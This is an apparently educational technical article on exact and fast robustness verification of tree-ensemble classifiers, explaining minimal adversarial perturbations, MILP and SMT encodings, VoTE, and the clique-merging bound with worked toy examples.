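# Fast and exact robustness verification of tree ensembles, and why their results can disagree

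## What a robustness verifier for tree ensembles reports

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning classifier that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, remain standard tools for tabular data such as patient records, loan applications and network traffic logs. A small, deliberate change to an input can flip the output of such a model. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) compared several types of classifier on handwritten digits and found that tree ensembles, although competitive in accuracy, were consistently the easiest to fool, easier even than a deep neural network. A robustness verifier is a program that takes a model and an input and tries to prove that no change up to a stated size leads to a wrong output.

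### Trees, ensembles and boxes

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold and sends the input down one of two branches, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A random forest trains each tree on its own random resample of the training data and usually chooses each split from a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and averaging their outputs reduces the effect of those mistakes. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another and fits each new tree to the error left by the earlier ones.

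After training, both kinds can take the same form. Kantchelian and colleagues treat them as a sum of the values of the leaves that the input reaches, one per tree. The ensemble predicts one class if the sum is above zero and the other class if it is not. Some forests take a majority vote instead. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) contrasts such voting with boosted trees, which add raw scores and only then apply a threshold. With two classes, a vote is still a sum, in which each leaf is worth +1 or −1. For more than two classes, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares the correct class with each rival in turn, so each comparison again depends on the sign of a sum.

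A toy lending model with two trees illustrates the arithmetic. Its features are income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and it outputs "approve" when the sum of the trees' outputs is positive.

- Tree A gives −1 if income is below 0.45. Otherwise it gives +2 if debt is below 0.80, and −3 if debt is 0.80 or more.
- Tree B gives +2 if income is below 0.58, and −1 otherwise.

An applicant with income 0.50 and debt 0.50 gets +2 from each tree. The total is +4, so the model approves the loan. We assume approval is correct.

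Every leaf has a box, the region of input space that leads to it, defined by one interval per feature. The box of the −3 leaf in tree A covers incomes of at least 0.45 and debts of at least 0.80. An input can reach two leaves only if their boxes overlap. The −1 leaf of tree A requires an income below 0.45 and the −1 leaf of tree B requires an income of at least 0.58, so no applicant can reach both.

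The ensemble's total is constant within the box formed by the overlap of one leaf from each tree, so a verifier can reason about a finite number of leaf combinations instead of infinitely many individual points. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, call each possible combination an output configuration. The number of combinations can still be enormous (a hundred trees with eight leaves each give 8¹⁰⁰, including impossible ones), and Kantchelian and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete.

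### Evasion attacks and the smallest change that works

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input of a finished model to get a wrong output and leaves the model itself alone. Spammers do this when they reword a message until it passes the filter. To say how robust a model is, one has to fix how to measure the size of a change. Kantchelian and colleagues work with four measures, among them the number of altered features and the ordinary straight-line distance. Most work on tree ensembles uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single feature. The allowed inputs around x then form the ℓ∞ ball of perturbation size ε:

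Ball(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i }

This ball is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three, because the attacker may move every feature at once, each by up to ε.

The meaning of a value of ε depends on the scale of the features. Chen and colleagues rescale their data to the range from 0 to 1 so that perturbation sizes are comparable across datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses network traffic data on a standardised logarithmic scale, where ε = 0.2 amounts to roughly doubling a typical feature and ε = 0.5 to multiplying it by about five.

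The minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input. For a model f and an input x with correct label y,

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

If the model already gets x wrong, r* is zero. For a tree ensemble one can find r* by measuring the distance from x to each region where the total has the wrong sign. The distance to a box is easy to compute. A feature that already lies in its interval contributes nothing, any other feature contributes the gap to the nearest edge, and the largest contribution is the distance. For the loan applicant the full list is short:

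| Leaf of tree A | Leaf of tree B | Region where both apply | Total | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | income from 0.45 to below 0.58, debt below 0.80 | +4 | 0 |
| −1 | +2 | income below 0.45 | +1 | just over 0.05 |
| +2 | −1 | income 0.58 or more, debt below 0.80 | +1 | 0.08 |
| −3 | +2 | income from 0.45 to below 0.58, debt 0.80 or more | −1 | 0.30 |
| −3 | −1 | income 0.58 or more, debt 0.80 or more | −4 | 0.30 |
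| −1 | −1 | none | – | – |

The nearest region with a negative total is 0.30 away, so r* = 0.30. The decision stays the same at any ε below that, and at ε = 0.30 a change in debt alone flips it.

A verifier can check whether an input is safe at a given ε, or it can compute r*. Knowing r* determines whether the input is safe at every ε. Conversely, a binary search over ε approximates r* through repeated safety checks. For the applicant, a complete verifier would find ε = 0.5 unsafe, 0.25 safe, 0.375 unsafe and 0.3125 unsafe, converging towards r* = 0.30. Chen and colleagues use ten such steps in their experiments.

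### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never calls an input robust when it is not. It is complete, or exact, if it also settles every input correctly given enough time and memory. According to *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of verification for neural networks, an answer of "not verified" from a complete verifier guarantees that a harmful change exists. If the verifier is incomplete, the input may be fragile or the method may be too crude to prove it safe.

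The simplest incomplete method for trees adds up the worst leaf value that each tree can reach within the ball. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this bound. For the loan applicant at ε = 0.1, trees A and B can each fall to −1, so the bound on the total is −2, which is too low to prove the applicant safe. The true worst total is +1, because the two bad leaves require incompatible incomes. The method is still sound, since the minimum of a sum is never below the sum of the separate minima. It proves the applicant safe for every ε below 0.08, where the −1 leaf of tree B is out of reach, and so gives 0.08 as a lower bound on r*, whose true value is 0.30.

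An attack algorithm gives an upper bound on r*. Suppose it tries income 0.60 and debt 0.85. The total is −4 and the largest change is 0.35, so r* cannot exceed 0.35. Without the exact answer, we would know only that r* lies between 0.08 and 0.35.

### Three accuracies and their order

Researchers usually report one figure for a whole test set at a fixed ε. Robust accuracy is the true share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly, both unchanged and under every allowed change (in some papers, the prediction only has to stay the same). Verified accuracy is the share that a verifier proves robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack.

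For one model, one test set and one set of allowed changes, these always stand in the same order:

verified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The left half follows from soundness, because every input with a valid proof is robust. The right half holds because each successful attack produces an altered input that the model gets wrong. Whoever runs the attack can check this directly, and it proves that the original input is not robust.

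Suppose someone runs both a sound but incomplete verifier and an attack on each of ten test inputs, and later obtains the exact answers.

| Test inputs | Incomplete verifier | Attack | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proof of safety | finds nothing | robust |
| 6 | no proof | finds nothing | robust |
| 7 | no proof | finds nothing | not robust |
| 8 and 9 | no proof | finds a misclassified variant | not robust |
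| 10 | misclassified from the start | misclassified from the start | not robust |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%, verified accuracy is 50% and accuracy under attack is 70%. Without the exact answers, inputs 6 and 7 look identical, and robust accuracy could be 50%, 60% or 70%. The exact answers show that it is 60%, because the verifier was too loose on input 6 and the attack was too weak on input 7. A reader could not have worked this out from the 50% and 70% figures alone. No input in such a table should ever have both a proof of safety and a working attack. If one does, there is a bug or the two programs were not solving the same problem.

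Exact methods can also leave a gap between the lower and upper bounds when time runs out. Zaro tested detectors of malicious network traffic with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an optimisation method with yes/no variables, and let the attacker alter 42 traffic features. For a random forest at ε = 0.5, the solver showed that between 98.8% and 99.3% of malicious flows are detected under every allowed change. Across all runs, 49 flows stayed undecided, either because the solver hit its time limit or because its solution did not evade detection by the real model. An attack that only queries the model's score left 99.7% of flows detected, which is above the solver's upper bound. Zaro rightly describes the worst result over a set of attacks as "not a certified bound".

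Papers use different names for these measures. Verified accuracy is often called "certified robust accuracy", as in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), a study of neural networks that also uses an attack for the upper limit. Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call the verified share "empirical robust accuracy", though elsewhere "empirical" tends to mean a test by attack. Andriushchenko and Hein report errors instead of accuracies, so their fast bound is an upper limit rather than a lower one. On the cod-rna dataset at ε = 0.025, boosted trees with ordinary training had an exact robust test error of 37.6%, and the fast bound was 47.1%. These correspond to a robust accuracy of 62.4% and a verified accuracy of 52.9%.

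Verified accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the verifier. Maleki and colleagues tested verifiers on a single neural network for handwritten digits. One method certified 14% of inputs, another that needed more computation certified 22%, and the two in sequence certified 36%, while the upper limit was 48%. This matters when researchers compare defences, the training methods meant to make models harder to fool, because verified accuracy may be close to robust accuracy for one model and far below it for another. For example, one model might have a verified accuracy of 60% and a robust accuracy of 62%, while another has 50% and 70%. Ranking them by verified accuracy would put the less robust model first.

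### Three meanings of "heuristic"

Researchers use "heuristic" for several methods with very different guarantees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) applies it to the 2019 verifier of Chen and colleagues, which merges trees in groups to tighten a bound. Here "heuristic" means that the bound may be loose, so the verifier can fail to certify a robust input, but any input it certifies is robust.

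Devos and colleagues use the word for a rule that decides which option a search algorithm explores next. Their program, Veritas, picks leaves one tree at a time and estimates the best total that the remaining trees could still add. The estimate may be too optimistic for the attacker but never too pessimistic, so the search cannot discard the true optimum, and its answer is exact if it runs to the end. For the loan applicant at ε = 0.1, where the attacker wants a low total, such a search would start with the −1 leaf of tree A. Only the +2 leaf of tree B is compatible with it, so the total is +1. The lowest total with the +2 leaf of tree A is also +1. This proves the applicant safe, which the tree-by-tree bound could not do. If Veritas stops early, its best estimate so far is still a valid bound.

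If what Andriushchenko and Hein call a "heuristic attack" finds no small change that flips the model's decision, that doesn't prove none exists. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) describe a fast attack of this kind. It starts from an altered input that the model already gets wrong and brings it closer to the original by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring combination of leaves, one that differs in a single tree. It can be thousands of times faster than MILP. But a limited search can miss changes that flip the decision. For example, a search that varied only the applicant's income would never push the total below +1, and would miss the change in debt that does flip the decision. Gerlach and colleagues also list this attack under verification, and mention that it gave "inconsistent results" in preliminary tests. Because that remark is about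 an attack, it is not evidence against the soundness of a bound like the one of Chen and colleagues.

From here on, "fast bound" means a quickly computed result that is sound but incomplete, giving a lower limit on r* for a single input or on robust accuracy for a test set. The term excludes attacks, even fast ones.

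## Proofs about exact verification and its cost

The value r* = 0.30 for the loan applicant came from listing six leaf combinations. A hundred trees usually have too many combinations to list, so an exact verifier has to find the nearest region with the wrong output, or prove that none lies within ε, without checking every combination. The best-known method is the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues, which *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) still describes as the most frequently used formulation.

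### The MILP for the loan model

A mixed-integer linear program minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and some of its variables may only be 0 or 1. In the version for trees, each distinct split has a yes/no variable, which equals 1 if the altered input passes that test. Each leaf has a variable that equals 1 if the altered input reaches it. For the loan model these are:

- p₁ = 1 if income is below 0.45, p₂ = 1 if income is below 0.58, and q = 1 if debt is below 0.80
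- a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the leaves of tree A worth −1, +2 and −3
- b₁ and b₂ for the leaves of tree B worth +2 and −1

One more variable, t, is the size of the change. The solver minimises t subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₂ | an income below 0.45 is also below 0.58 |
| a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1 | each tree has one active leaf |
| a₁ = p₁ = 1 − (a₂ + a₃) | first split of tree A |
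| a₂ ≤ q ≤ 1 − a₃ | second split of tree A |
| b₁ = p₂ = 1 − b₂ | split of tree B |
| −a₁ + 2a₂ − 3a₃ + 2b₁ − b₂ ≤ 0 | the model rejects the altered application |
| 0.0501p₁ + 0.08(1 − p₂) ≤ t | change in income |
| 0.30(1 − q) ≤ t | change in debt |

Without the first constraint, the solver could set p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 and combine the −1 leaves of both trees, although no applicant can reach both. It would then report 0.13 instead of 0.30. The second split of tree A needs inequalities because an input with a low income never reaches it. In that case, a₂ and a₃ are both 0 and q may take either value.

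The last two rows turn splits into distances, again measured to the nearest edge of an interval. The applicant's income has to fall by more than 0.05 to get below 0.45, and no smallest such change exists. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore add a guard value of 0.0001, which gives the 0.0501. The program's size grows in proportion to the model's, and the program can also include rules about which inputs are possible, such as that exactly one of several yes/no features is set.

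A MILP solver usually works by branch and bound. It first lets the yes/no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. Every solution of the original problem also solves the easier one, so the easier problem's minimum is a lower bound on r*. For the applicant, this first bound is 0.06, from p₁ = p₂ = q = 0.8, which corresponds to no actual application. The solver then picks a variable, here q, and tries both values. With q = 1 there is no solution, even a fractional one. With q = 0 the minimum is 0.30, and a whole-number solution attains it, so the search ends after one branching. On a large ensemble, the number of branches can grow exponentially. To limit branching, Kantchelian and colleagues declare only the split variables as yes/no, which is enough because the constraints then force every leaf variable to 0 or 1.

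### Minimising the change or testing one ε

To test a single perturbation size, one drops the objective and adds the constraint t ≤ ε. At ε = 0.25 this forces q = 1, and no values of the other variables give a total of zero or less, which proves the applicant safe. At ε = 0.35 a solution exists, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds without showing that no smaller change would work.

Gerlach and colleagues therefore call the fixed-ε problem potentially much easier. The advantage disappears in the worst case, since a binary search over ε recovers r* and Chen and colleagues note that the two problems have the same order of complexity. In practice, a small ε also removes many leaves from the problem because their boxes lie outside the ball.

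One can also fix ε and minimise the model's total. For the applicant at ε = 0.1, the minimum is +1. The solver can stop as soon as its lower bound on the total is above zero, which proves safety, or as soon as it finds a total of zero or less. An objective can speed up the search even when any solution would do. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, studied sensitivity, meaning whether two inputs that differ only in certain chosen features can get different outputs. They needed only one such pair, but having the solver maximise the difference between the outputs made it significantly faster.

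### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive total is NP-complete. They start from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem where the task is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂". They turn each clause into a tree that tests its three variables in turn, with a feature value above 0.5 standing for "true". The one path that makes the clause false ends in a leaf with value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf has value +1.

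An assignment that satisfies every clause gives a total of m. If any clause fails, the total is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. The ensemble therefore has a positive total for some input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ensembles would also solve 3-SAT fast. The problem is also in NP, because we can check a proposed input by running the model on it.

The theorem rules out a method that is both exact and fast on every ensemble, unless P = NP. It doesn't imply that any particular trained model is hard to verify, and Kantchelian and colleagues suggest that models from ordinary training may be easy in practice. Their solver found the optimal changes for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4. But on a model with 1,000 trees of depth 6, trained on altered digits to make it more robust, the solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine. The theorem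 also doesn't determine how loose a fast bound is on a given model, since a bound can equal r* on many inputs and still be loose on the ensembles built from hard formulas.

Hardness also depends on the exact question. Varshney and colleagues prove that sensitivity is NP-hard even for stumps, which are trees with a single split. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of a given set of integers add up to k. Each integer becomes a stump that outputs either 0 or that integer, and a last stump outputs −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Changing the last stump's feature flips the sign of the total only if the chosen integers add up to k. Checking one input within an ℓ∞ ball, however, is easy for stumps, because the attacker can choose the worst value of each feature separately.

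### A finer bound: trees, leaves and features

Chen and colleagues showed that computing r* for a single tree takes time proportional to the number of nodes. The algorithm goes through the tree once, tracks how far the input would have to move to reach each node, and returns the smallest distance to a leaf with the wrong label.

The verification problem for K trees can be translated into a graph. Every leaf whose box meets the ball is a node, and an edge connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. If we pick one leaf from each tree, some input in the ball reaches all K leaves exactly when they form a clique.

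This works because boxes whose sides run along the feature axes all share a point if every two of them overlap. Other shapes may not, as when three pencils laid in a triangle touch in pairs but no point belongs to all three. On any single feature, if every two of the boxes' intervals overlap, the largest lower end lies below the smallest upper end, so all the intervals share some values. Since this holds for every feature, the boxes share a point.

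Exact verification then amounts to a search through cliques, and the theorem states that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features it takes

min{ O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ) }

time. The first term counts the ways of choosing one leaf per tree. The second comes from a known limit on the number of maximal cliques in a graph of boxes. As a rough intuition, Kn leaves have at most 2Kn interval ends on each feature, and these ends cut the whole space into about (2Kn)ᵈ cells.

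For a hundred trees with eight leaves each, nᴷ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With two features, the second term is only 1,600² = 2.56 million, which a computer can handle easily. With ten features it is about 10³², and from 29 features on it exceeds the first term. So exact verification takes polynomial time if either the number of features or the number of trees is fixed, but for most practical models neither term is small enough to guarantee a reasonable running time. Both terms are upper limits, and a solver may finish far sooner.

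### SMT solvers and VoTE

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values of the variables can make a formula of logic and arithmetic true. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applies the solver Z3 to models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. Each tree becomes a nested if-then-else expression. Tree B of the loan model, for example, would be "if income < 0.58 then 2, else −1". The solver receives the sum of these expressions and the negation of the property to prove. For robustness, the negation is that some input in the ball gets the wrong output. The solver either returns such an input or proves that none exists, and for formulas of this type it always finishes eventually.

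Kumar's checks typically took under 5 seconds for 100 trees of depth 5 and four features, but some properties took longer. Proving that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk took 480 seconds, because the solver had to compare two copies of a model. Checking the trees one by one proved the same property in 0.6 seconds total, since a sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing. If one tree had failed, this method would not have settled whether the whole model had the property, because the other trees might have offset the decrease.

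VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) is written only for trees. The version in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) goes through every feasible combination of leaves and checks each region of constant output. Devos and colleagues point out that the number of these regions grows exponentially. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore start with a bound that is quick to compute for a whole region. If the bound is inconclusive, VoTE splits the region along the leaves of one tree and repeats the check on each piece. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) formalises this procedure as a recursive algorithm.

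For the loan applicant at ε = 0.1, the quick bound on the total is −2, which is inconclusive. If VoTE then splits the ball along tree A, the bound rises to +1 on both pieces, which completes the proof. In the worst case, VoTE has to split along every tree and ends up with the full enumeration, so the method is exact even though the bound is loose.

The gain was large for a random forest of 25 trees of depth 15 that detects vehicle collisions, where the time to verify the test set fell from 1,637 seconds to 2. Verifying 50 boosted trees of depth 10 on a whole test set of handwritten digit images, with all 784 pixels free to change, took about six and a half hours. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report no result for 75 trees of that depth.

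### Exact tools in 2025 and 2026

For r* and local robustness, the main exact options remain the MILP, VoTE and the search program Veritas. Much recent work deals with properties of the whole input space. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, built SensPB, which encodes sensitivity as linear constraints on yes/no variables alone. Varshney and colleagues returned to the MILP for the same problem with their program SViM. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for places where a small increase in one feature makes the output jump and then jump back. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, estimate the number of regions from which a change in the chosen features can shift the output by more than a set margin, with a guaranteed error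 and confidence level.

| Work | Question | Reported sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar | physical rules | 100 trees, depth 5; typically under 5 seconds per check |
| Ahmad and colleagues | sensitivity | 200 trees, depth 6: 16 seconds on average; 100 trees, depth 8: about 20 minutes on average, with some runs cut off after an hour |
| Varshney and colleagues | sensitivity | up to 800 trees, depth 8 |
| Chandra and colleagues | glitches | up to 1,000 trees, depth 8; most cases within about 1.5 hours |
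| Naik and colleagues | number of sensitive regions | 10 to 100 trees, depth 3 to 6 |

These sizes don't apply directly to robustness. A robustness check starts from a known input and can ignore everything outside the ball around it, whereas a sensitivity check has to search the whole space for two inputs. Counting examples is also harder than finding one. The number of trees is a poor guide to difficulty too. SensPB took 331 seconds on average on a model with 60 trees of depth 8, about twenty times as long as on the one with 200 trees of depth 6.

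Running time also depends on the encoding. The original MILP is slower than SensPB when used directly for sensitivity. Varshney and colleagues added the objective described above and constraints that follow from the existing ones, which made their program about ten times faster than SensPB. They prove that the extra constraints leave the set of solutions unchanged. Two exact encodings of the same problem may therefore differ greatly in running time, but they must give the same answer if both finish.

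### What "exact" depends on in practice

As it searches, a MILP solver tracks an upper and a lower bound on r*. The upper bound is the distance to the best altered input found so far, and the lower bound covers all unexplored branches. The difference between them is the optimality gap, and the user can set a gap at which the solver stops and reports success. If that gap is 1% and the reported distance is 0.300, r* could be as low as 0.297.

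How a fast bound should compare with the solver's result depends on which of the two numbers a paper reports. The solver's best solution is a working attack, so a sound fast bound can't exceed it by more than rounding, however large the gap. A fast method can legitimately beat the solver's own lower bound, as in the loan example, where the tree-by-tree bound is 0.08 and the solver's first bound is 0.06.

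Solvers also accept constraints that hold to within a small numerical tolerance, so they may count a total very close to zero as a misclassification when the real model still gives the right answer. The guard value of 0.0001 can also make r* look larger by up to that amount. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, stores numbers in 32 bits, whereas an SMT solver calculates exactly. Kumar therefore rounded all thresholds and inputs to 32 bits and ran every counterexample through the real model.

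Such a rerun can expose a false attack but not a false proof of safety, which depends on a correct encoding. For example, XGBoost keeps a constant base score separately from its trees, and leaving it out would shift every total. In SensPB, Ahmad and colleagues round the leaf values so that a "pass" is always valid, although a reported pair of inputs may miss the required confidence. With their settings and 100 trees, each raw total can fall about 0.1 short of the required 0.62, so the two inputs still belong to different classes.

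### When the solver stops early

A minimisation that runs out of time still gives a valid interval for r*, if the paper reports both the lower and upper bounds. For their hardened model, Kantchelian and colleagues gave the solver an hour per problem, started it from the result of a fast attack, and reported the best solution it found. Those figures are upper bounds on the smallest change, so the model may be less robust than reported.

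This affects their two conclusions differently. The first is that the hardened model is more robust than a support vector machine (a different type of classifier) when the attacker wants to alter as few pixels as possible. The figures for the support vector machine also come from an attack, so both models have only upper bounds and the order isn't proved. The second is that the hardened model is less robust than the original boosted model under the other three measures of distance, including the ℓ∞ norm. This conclusion holds even though the solver never finished, because the hardened model's upper bounds are below the original model's exact values.

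If a fixed-ε test times out without a solution or a proof, the input's robustness remains unknown. Suppose that out of 1,000 test inputs a solver proves 700 robust, finds that 250 are not, and leaves 50 undecided. Robust accuracy is then between 70% and 75%. Counting the undecided inputs as robust would give 75%, which is an upper limit. Leaving them out would give 73.7%, which is neither an upper nor a lower limit, and the inputs that time out are unlikely to be typical. In one of the longer VoTE runs, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that a single image took 34% of the total time.

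Time limits distort comparisons of speed too. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* compares a new verifier with the MILP and with SILVA, which analyses whole ranges of inputs at once, and stops both after 30 seconds per input. On a series of models with up to 125 trees, the new verifier was from 10 to more than 400 times faster. The limit caps the running time of the slower programs, so the true speedup is larger, as stated in the paper.

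## Proofs about fast bounds: how the clique method works and which way it errs

An exact solver that runs out of time can leave an input undecided. The clique method of Chen and colleagues computes a bound instead, and the user decides how much computation to use to tighten it. The method uses the same graph as their exact algorithm, where each leaf is a node and an edge joins two leaves whose boxes overlap. But it looks for cliques only within small groups of trees and then adds up the worst result from each group. Devos and colleagues call the method MERGE.

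The loan model is too small to show how this works, because merging its two trees already gives the exact answer. The example below has four trees and two features, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1.

| Tree | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 if x₁ ≤ 0.6, otherwise +1 |
| 2 | +1.5 if x₁ ≤ 0.4, otherwise −1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 if x₂ ≤ 0.65, +0.5 if x₂ is above 0.65 and up to 0.9, +1 above that |
| 4 | +0.4 if x₂ ≤ 0.35, otherwise −0.3 |

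The input (0.5, 0.5) gets a total of −2 − 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −4.3. We assume that a negative total is correct, so the attacker tries to raise the total and a verifier has to show that it stays below zero. In the loan example, the attacker tried to lower the total.

### Reachable leaves and the simple sum

At ε = 0.2, both features can take any value between 0.3 and 0.7. The method first discards every leaf whose box lies outside this ball. This removes only the +1 leaf of tree 3, which needs x₂ above 0.9.

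The quickest bound is the tree-by-tree sum from the loan example, here with the largest remaining leaf of each tree. If v* is the highest total that any input in the ball can get, and Vₖ is the set of reachable leaves of tree k, then

v* ≤ Σₖ max { vᵢ : i in Vₖ }

where vᵢ is the value of leaf i. In the example the sum is 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = +3.4. Since this is above zero, the input stays unresolved.

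No input gets +3.4. The +1 leaf of tree 1 requires x₁ above 0.6, while the +1.5 leaf of tree 2 requires x₁ of at most 0.4. The leaves from trees 3 and 4 require similarly incompatible values of x₂. The simple sum ignores such conflicts, and under the ℓ∞ norm they are the only reason it is loose. If no two trees tested the same feature, the attacker could choose the worst leaf of each tree independently, and the sum would be exact.

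*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* gives an approximate bound that combines the bounds of the separate trees. Chen and colleagues point out that this bound is a special case of their method, in which the method stops before any merging.

### Why overlap in pairs is enough

The graph for ε = 0.2 has eight nodes, two for each tree. Picking one leaf per tree gives 16 combinations, but only nine are cliques because two edges are missing. There is no edge between the +1 leaf of tree 1 and the +1.5 leaf of tree 2, or between the +0.5 leaf of tree 3 and the +0.4 leaf of tree 4. The highest total among the nine cliques is −0.3, which is the exact value of v*.

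This count is correct only if every clique corresponds to a real input. As in exact verification, this holds because boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common point. An ℓ∞ ball is also a box, so if a set of leaves overlap in pairs and the ball overlaps each of them, some input in the ball reaches all of them.

The common region is also a box, since its interval on each feature runs from the largest lower end to the smallest upper end. So once a program has found that two leaves overlap, it can store their common region as a single new node whose value is the sum of the two leaf values. To add a third tree, it compares this node with each of the third tree's leaves, without going back to the original pair.

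### The path calculation

Accounting for conflicts between neighbouring trees gives a tighter bound than the simple sum. With the trees arranged in a row, a path picks one leaf from each tree, and each leaf must overlap the one before it. The highest total over all such paths is an upper bound on v*.

There is no need to list all the paths. For each leaf i, the program stores dᵢ, the highest total of any path that ends there:

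dᵢ = vᵢ + max { dⱼ : leaf j belongs to the previous tree and overlaps with leaf i }

For the example at ε = 0.2, with the trees in their original order, this gives:

| Tree | Leaf | Best total up to this leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1.5 | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | +1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 |
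| 4 | −0.3 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

The highest total in the last tree is −0.3, so the input is safe. The calculation found both conflicts because each was between adjacent trees.

When the trees are ordered 1, 3, 2, 4, neighbouring trees never test the same feature, and the path calculation again gives +3.4. The best path goes from the +1 leaf of tree 1 through the +0.5 leaf of tree 3 to the +1.5 leaf of tree 2. Each step is possible on its own, but the whole path requires x₁ to be both above 0.6 and at most 0.4.

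The running time grows with the number of edges between neighbouring trees, which can be large after merging. Chen and colleagues found the path calculation noticeably slower than the simple sum at the same settings. Their main results use the simple sum. They report the path calculation in an appendix, where they used less merging for some models to save time.

### Merging trees in groups

Merging resolves every conflict within a group of trees. The user chooses the group size T and the number of levels L. At the first level, the program splits the list of trees into groups of T neighbouring trees and finds every clique within each group. Each clique becomes a new node with its own box and value, so a merged group looks like a single, larger tree. At the next level, the program merges these groups T at a time in the same way. After L levels, it applies the simple sum or the path calculation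 to the groups that remain.

With T = 2 and L = 1, the example has two groups. At ε = 0.2, their nodes are:

| Trees 1 and 2 | Value | Trees 3 and 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.4 | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | x₂ ≤ 0.35 | −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 |
| x₁ above 0.4, up to 0.6 | −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 | x₂ above 0.35, up to 0.65 | −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 |
| x₁ above 0.6 | +1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | x₂ above 0.65, up to 0.9 | +0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 |

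The largest values are −0.5 and +0.2. Their sum is −0.3, which proves the input safe.

After L levels, each full group contains Tᴸ trees. If there are enough levels to merge everything into one group, the remaining nodes are the cliques of the whole graph and the bound equals v*, but the amount of computation can rise steeply before that point. For a hundred trees with eight leaves each and T = 2, a group has up to 64 nodes after one level, 4,096 after two and about 16.8 million after three. These are upper limits, since the ball excludes some leaves and many of the others don't overlap. For fixed T and L, the running time is polynomial in the number of trees and leaves.

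With T fixed, adding a level never loosens the bound. Each larger group combines whole smaller groups, and the highest value they can reach together is at most the sum of their separate maxima. The program can therefore stop after any level and still return a valid bound, which makes it an anytime method.

Changing T has a less predictable effect. T = 2 with two levels and T = 4 with one level produce the same groups of four, and therefore the same bound. But T = 3 can give a looser bound than T = 2, because the groups have different boundaries. In the example, T = 3 groups trees 1, 2 and 3 and leaves tree 4 alone. At ε = 0.2, the first group's largest value is 0 and tree 4's is +0.4, so the bound is +0.4 and the input stays unresolved. Chen and colleagues found that larger cliques gave tighter bounds on a 20-tree model for diabetes data, but this is not guaranteed.

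The path calculation without merging gives a bound at least as tight as merging neighbouring pairs of trees once and then taking the simple sum. On every path, the two leaves from each of those pairs overlap, so the path's total can't exceed the sum of the pairs' maxima.

### Why the bound can only understate robustness

Let b be the bound that the method returns for a given ε. We want to show that v* ≤ b, whatever the groups.

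Any altered input x′ in the ball reaches one leaf in each tree, and x′ lies in the boxes of all these leaves. The program therefore keeps all of them in the first step and joins every two with an edge, because their boxes share x′. So within each group these leaves form a clique, and the merged group contains a node for that clique. The total at x′ is the sum of the values of these nodes, one per group. Each value is at most the largest in its group, so the total is at most b.

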